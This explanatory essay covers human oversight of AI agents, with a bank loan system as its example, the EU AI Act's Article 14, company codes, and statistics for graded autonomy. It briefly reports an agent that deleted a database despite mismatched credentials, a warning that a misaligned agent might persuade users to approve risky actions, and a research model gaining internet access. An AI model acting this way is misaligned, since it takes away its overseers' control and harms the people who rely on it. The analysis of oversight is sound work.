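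Their analysis classifies risks without measuring how often they occur, so it supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy better than it supports a ban at a particular level of autonomy. The scope of a ban also depends on the definition of "fully autonomous", which Mitchell and colleagues apply to systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. A loan system that paid out money with no officer involved would be at Feng and colleagues' highest level, but would not meet this definition if its modules could use only the tools the bank gave them. A coding agent that writes programs in a closed sandbox would not meet it either, although Mitchell and colleagues' own table of levels classes any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous.

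According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Much simpler software already makes some decisions alone. For example, credit-scoring programs approve small loans at some large banks.

By contrast, Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says rules should instead ensure that people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. It bases this on usage records in which experienced users approved actions less often and interrupted more often. Anthropic also believes that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

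Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules. Its evidence also comes mostly from programming, where results are easier to check than in lending. An opponent of full autonomy could add that the ability to intervene is useless if the damage occurs before anyone can react, as happened at PocketOS.

Some agents also stop themselves to ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But Anthropic admits that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and the PocketOS agent did not stop at all.

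Others doubt that people can keep up under either arrangement. Reid and colleagues warn that multi-agent systems can overload human oversight before people can intervene. If the bank's system makes 40 tool calls on each of 1,000 applications a month, and an officer needs 33 seconds to judge each call, approving them all takes 367 hours a month. That is more than two full-time jobs, not counting the time to read memos. On this view, systems must rely more on automatic limits, such as narrow permissions, spending caps and programs that block forbidden actions.

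The experiments in which reviewers missed many planted errors strengthen this argument. They also weaken the case for stopping just short of full autonomy, since a person who approves almost everything provides less control than the design suggests. Mitchell and Ghosh themselves argued in their 2026 paper with Passi that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Feng and colleagues also warn that, at the approver level, a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

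However, an automatic limit covers only what its designer anticipated. A cap on payments would stop the system from lending the bakery $2.5 million, but it would not detect that $18,000 of the bakery's income came from an insurer. Someone also has to set the cap, decide when to raise it and deal with the cases it blocks. Supporters of human control can reasonably count such limits as human control in advance, and a system that cannot exceed them is not fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition.

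There is therefore less disagreement about routine actions than about large loans. Few people would insist that an officer approve each web search if the harness keeps the researcher out of customer accounts. The dispute is harder to settle for a large loan, because no program can judge the whole decision and the bank cannot take back the money. Interrupting the system is too late once the payment has gone out, and a limit strict enough to prevent every bad loan would also prevent most good ones. An officer's approval is imperfect too, but it adds information if the officer has met the owner and has time to read the file.

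### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider, which supplies the system, can build the measures in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

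As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

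Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so it is compatible with much of what Anthropic recommends. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

None of this is binding yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

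The rules cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A European bank that installed a loan system in 2027 and later replaced the analyst's model would have to work out whether the replacement was a significant change.

It is also unclear whether the rules would cover the bakery's application. Annex III refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning individuals, not companies. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, gives consumer credit and mortgages as examples. Assessing only an incorporated bakery would seem to fall outside the category, but many banks also look at the owner's personal credit, and a module that scores the owner could fall within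 it. The bank could not avoid the rules by having an officer sign each decision. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reports that under the draft guidelines human involvement does not change a system's classification.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An officer can know about automation bias and still approve the $84,000. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The bank, not the software company, decides whether an officer has five files a day or fifty. Because the law requires oversight to be effective, a regulator might have grounds to object if officers sign off without catching errors, but would need evidence of how often they catch them.

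### Rules companies set for themselves

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under this code, the PocketOS agent should have stopped when its credentials did not match. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027. Even with a model that followed the code, a bank would need its harness to enforce permissions.

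OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes controls outside the model. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is fast enough for a run that goes wrong over minutes or hours, but too slow for a case like the PocketOS agent, which deleted a database in nine seconds. The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so the total delay also depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

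OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These rules are voluntary and apply to OpenAI's own models, but a bank could use the same structure and require a written safety case each time it gives its loan system more autonomy.

### Graded autonomy as a procedure

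Under graded autonomy, a system starts with little freedom and gains more only as evidence accumulates. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar approach to testing, in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. A bank could apply graded autonomy to the loan system as follows.

It first limits permissions. The modules can read the applicant's file, query the credit bureau and write drafts, but they cannot access the payment system or send email.

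The bank then separates actions it can reverse from those it can't. The system may recalculate a ratio or rewrite a memo as often as necessary. Paying out a loan is irreversible once the borrower spends the money, so the harness holds each payment for two days, during which an officer can cancel it. Refusing a loan also counts as irreversible, because the applicant may go elsewhere.

Next, the system runs alongside the officers, who decide each application as before and do not see its memo. A senior officer then goes back to the documents and judges whether the system's recommendation was right under the bank's policy. The senior officer should also check cases in which the officer and the system agree, since both may have made the same mistake, such as counting an insurance payout as income.

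If the results are good, officers start to use the memos, and the bank records how often they override them. This count can understate the system's error rate because officers may miss some errors. Suppose officers handle 300 files and correctly overturn four recommendations. A senior officer rechecks 60 of the other 296 and finds one more error, which suggests about five among all 296. The system was then wrong in about nine cases (3%), and the officers caught fewer than half of them. Counting only the overrides would have put the error rate at 1.3%. The 3% estimate is rough because it relies on one error found in 60 files.

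### How many error-free cases are enough?

Before the bank stops reviewing every file of a certain kind, it needs an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 error-free cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it needs 3,000 error-free cases.

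The earlier cost formula gives the threshold that the error rate must stay below. For the $50 review that catches 60% of errors and overturns no correct decisions, the threshold is 50/(0.6 × L), where L is the loss per error in dollars. The table applies this to three kinds of application, using invented monthly numbers.

| Application | Files per month | Loss per error | Review pays above | Error-free files needed | Time to collect them |
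|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000, regular income | 300 | $2,000 | 4.2% | 72 | About a week |
| About $250,000, regular income | 100 | $20,000 | 0.42% | 720 | About 7 months |
| About $250,000, with one-off income | 5 | $20,000 | 0.42% | 720 | 12 years |

The bakery belongs in the last row. The bank will replace the model many times in 12 years, so it can never collect enough evidence of this kind to stop reviewing such files. Pooling all 405 files would produce 720 cases in less than two months, but only about nine of them would have one-off income. Even if the model got all nine right, its error rate on such files could still be as high as 28%.

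Evidence also costs money. If a full recheck costs $200, rechecking the 72 small-loan files costs $14,400, and ending the $50 reviews saves $15,000 a month. For the large loans with regular income, the rechecks cost $144,000 and ending the reviews saves $5,000 a month, so the bank would need more than two years to recover the cost.

The numbers in the table are minimums. If the senior officer finds only 60% of the errors, the bank needs 1,200 apparently error-free files instead of 720. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.2%, less than half the permitted rate, has only a 24% chance of getting through 720 files without an error. The bank could instead test about 1,140 files and allow one error, or about 1,510 and allow two. It should choose the rule beforehand, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it keeps extending the test until the result looks good.

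The formula also weights every error equally and includes only the bank's losses. Someone wrongly refused a loan may lose the chance to open a shop, which is a reason to keep a person involved in refusals even when the bank's costs are low.

### Widening the scope and withdrawing it

On these figures, the bank could first let the system approve loans of up to $25,000 to businesses with regular income. Ordinary software would check the amount and the income category, and send everything else to an officer. A daily cap of $250,000 on automatic approvals would limit what a fault could cost before anyone noticed it, even if the estimated error rate were wrong. The larger loans would stay at the approver level until the bank had separate evidence for them.

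The bank should set the conditions for withdrawing this autonomy before granting it. Suppose a senior officer rechecks a random 30 of the 300 small loans each month. If the error rate has risen to 5%, the sample will contain at least one error in 79% of months and two or more in 45%. At a harmless 1%, those figures are 26% and 4%. The bank might therefore investigate after one error in a sample and return to full review after two.

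Some events, such as an attempt to use a forbidden tool or a payment above the limit, should trigger a return to full review the first time they happen. A new model, rewritten instructions or a new tool should send the system back to running beside human decisions, for the same reason that Feng and colleagues' certificates would need renewal. The bank also needs enough officers who can still assess a loan without the system. If it has cut their jobs to save the $15,000 a month, it will have nobody to take over 300 files when full review resumes.
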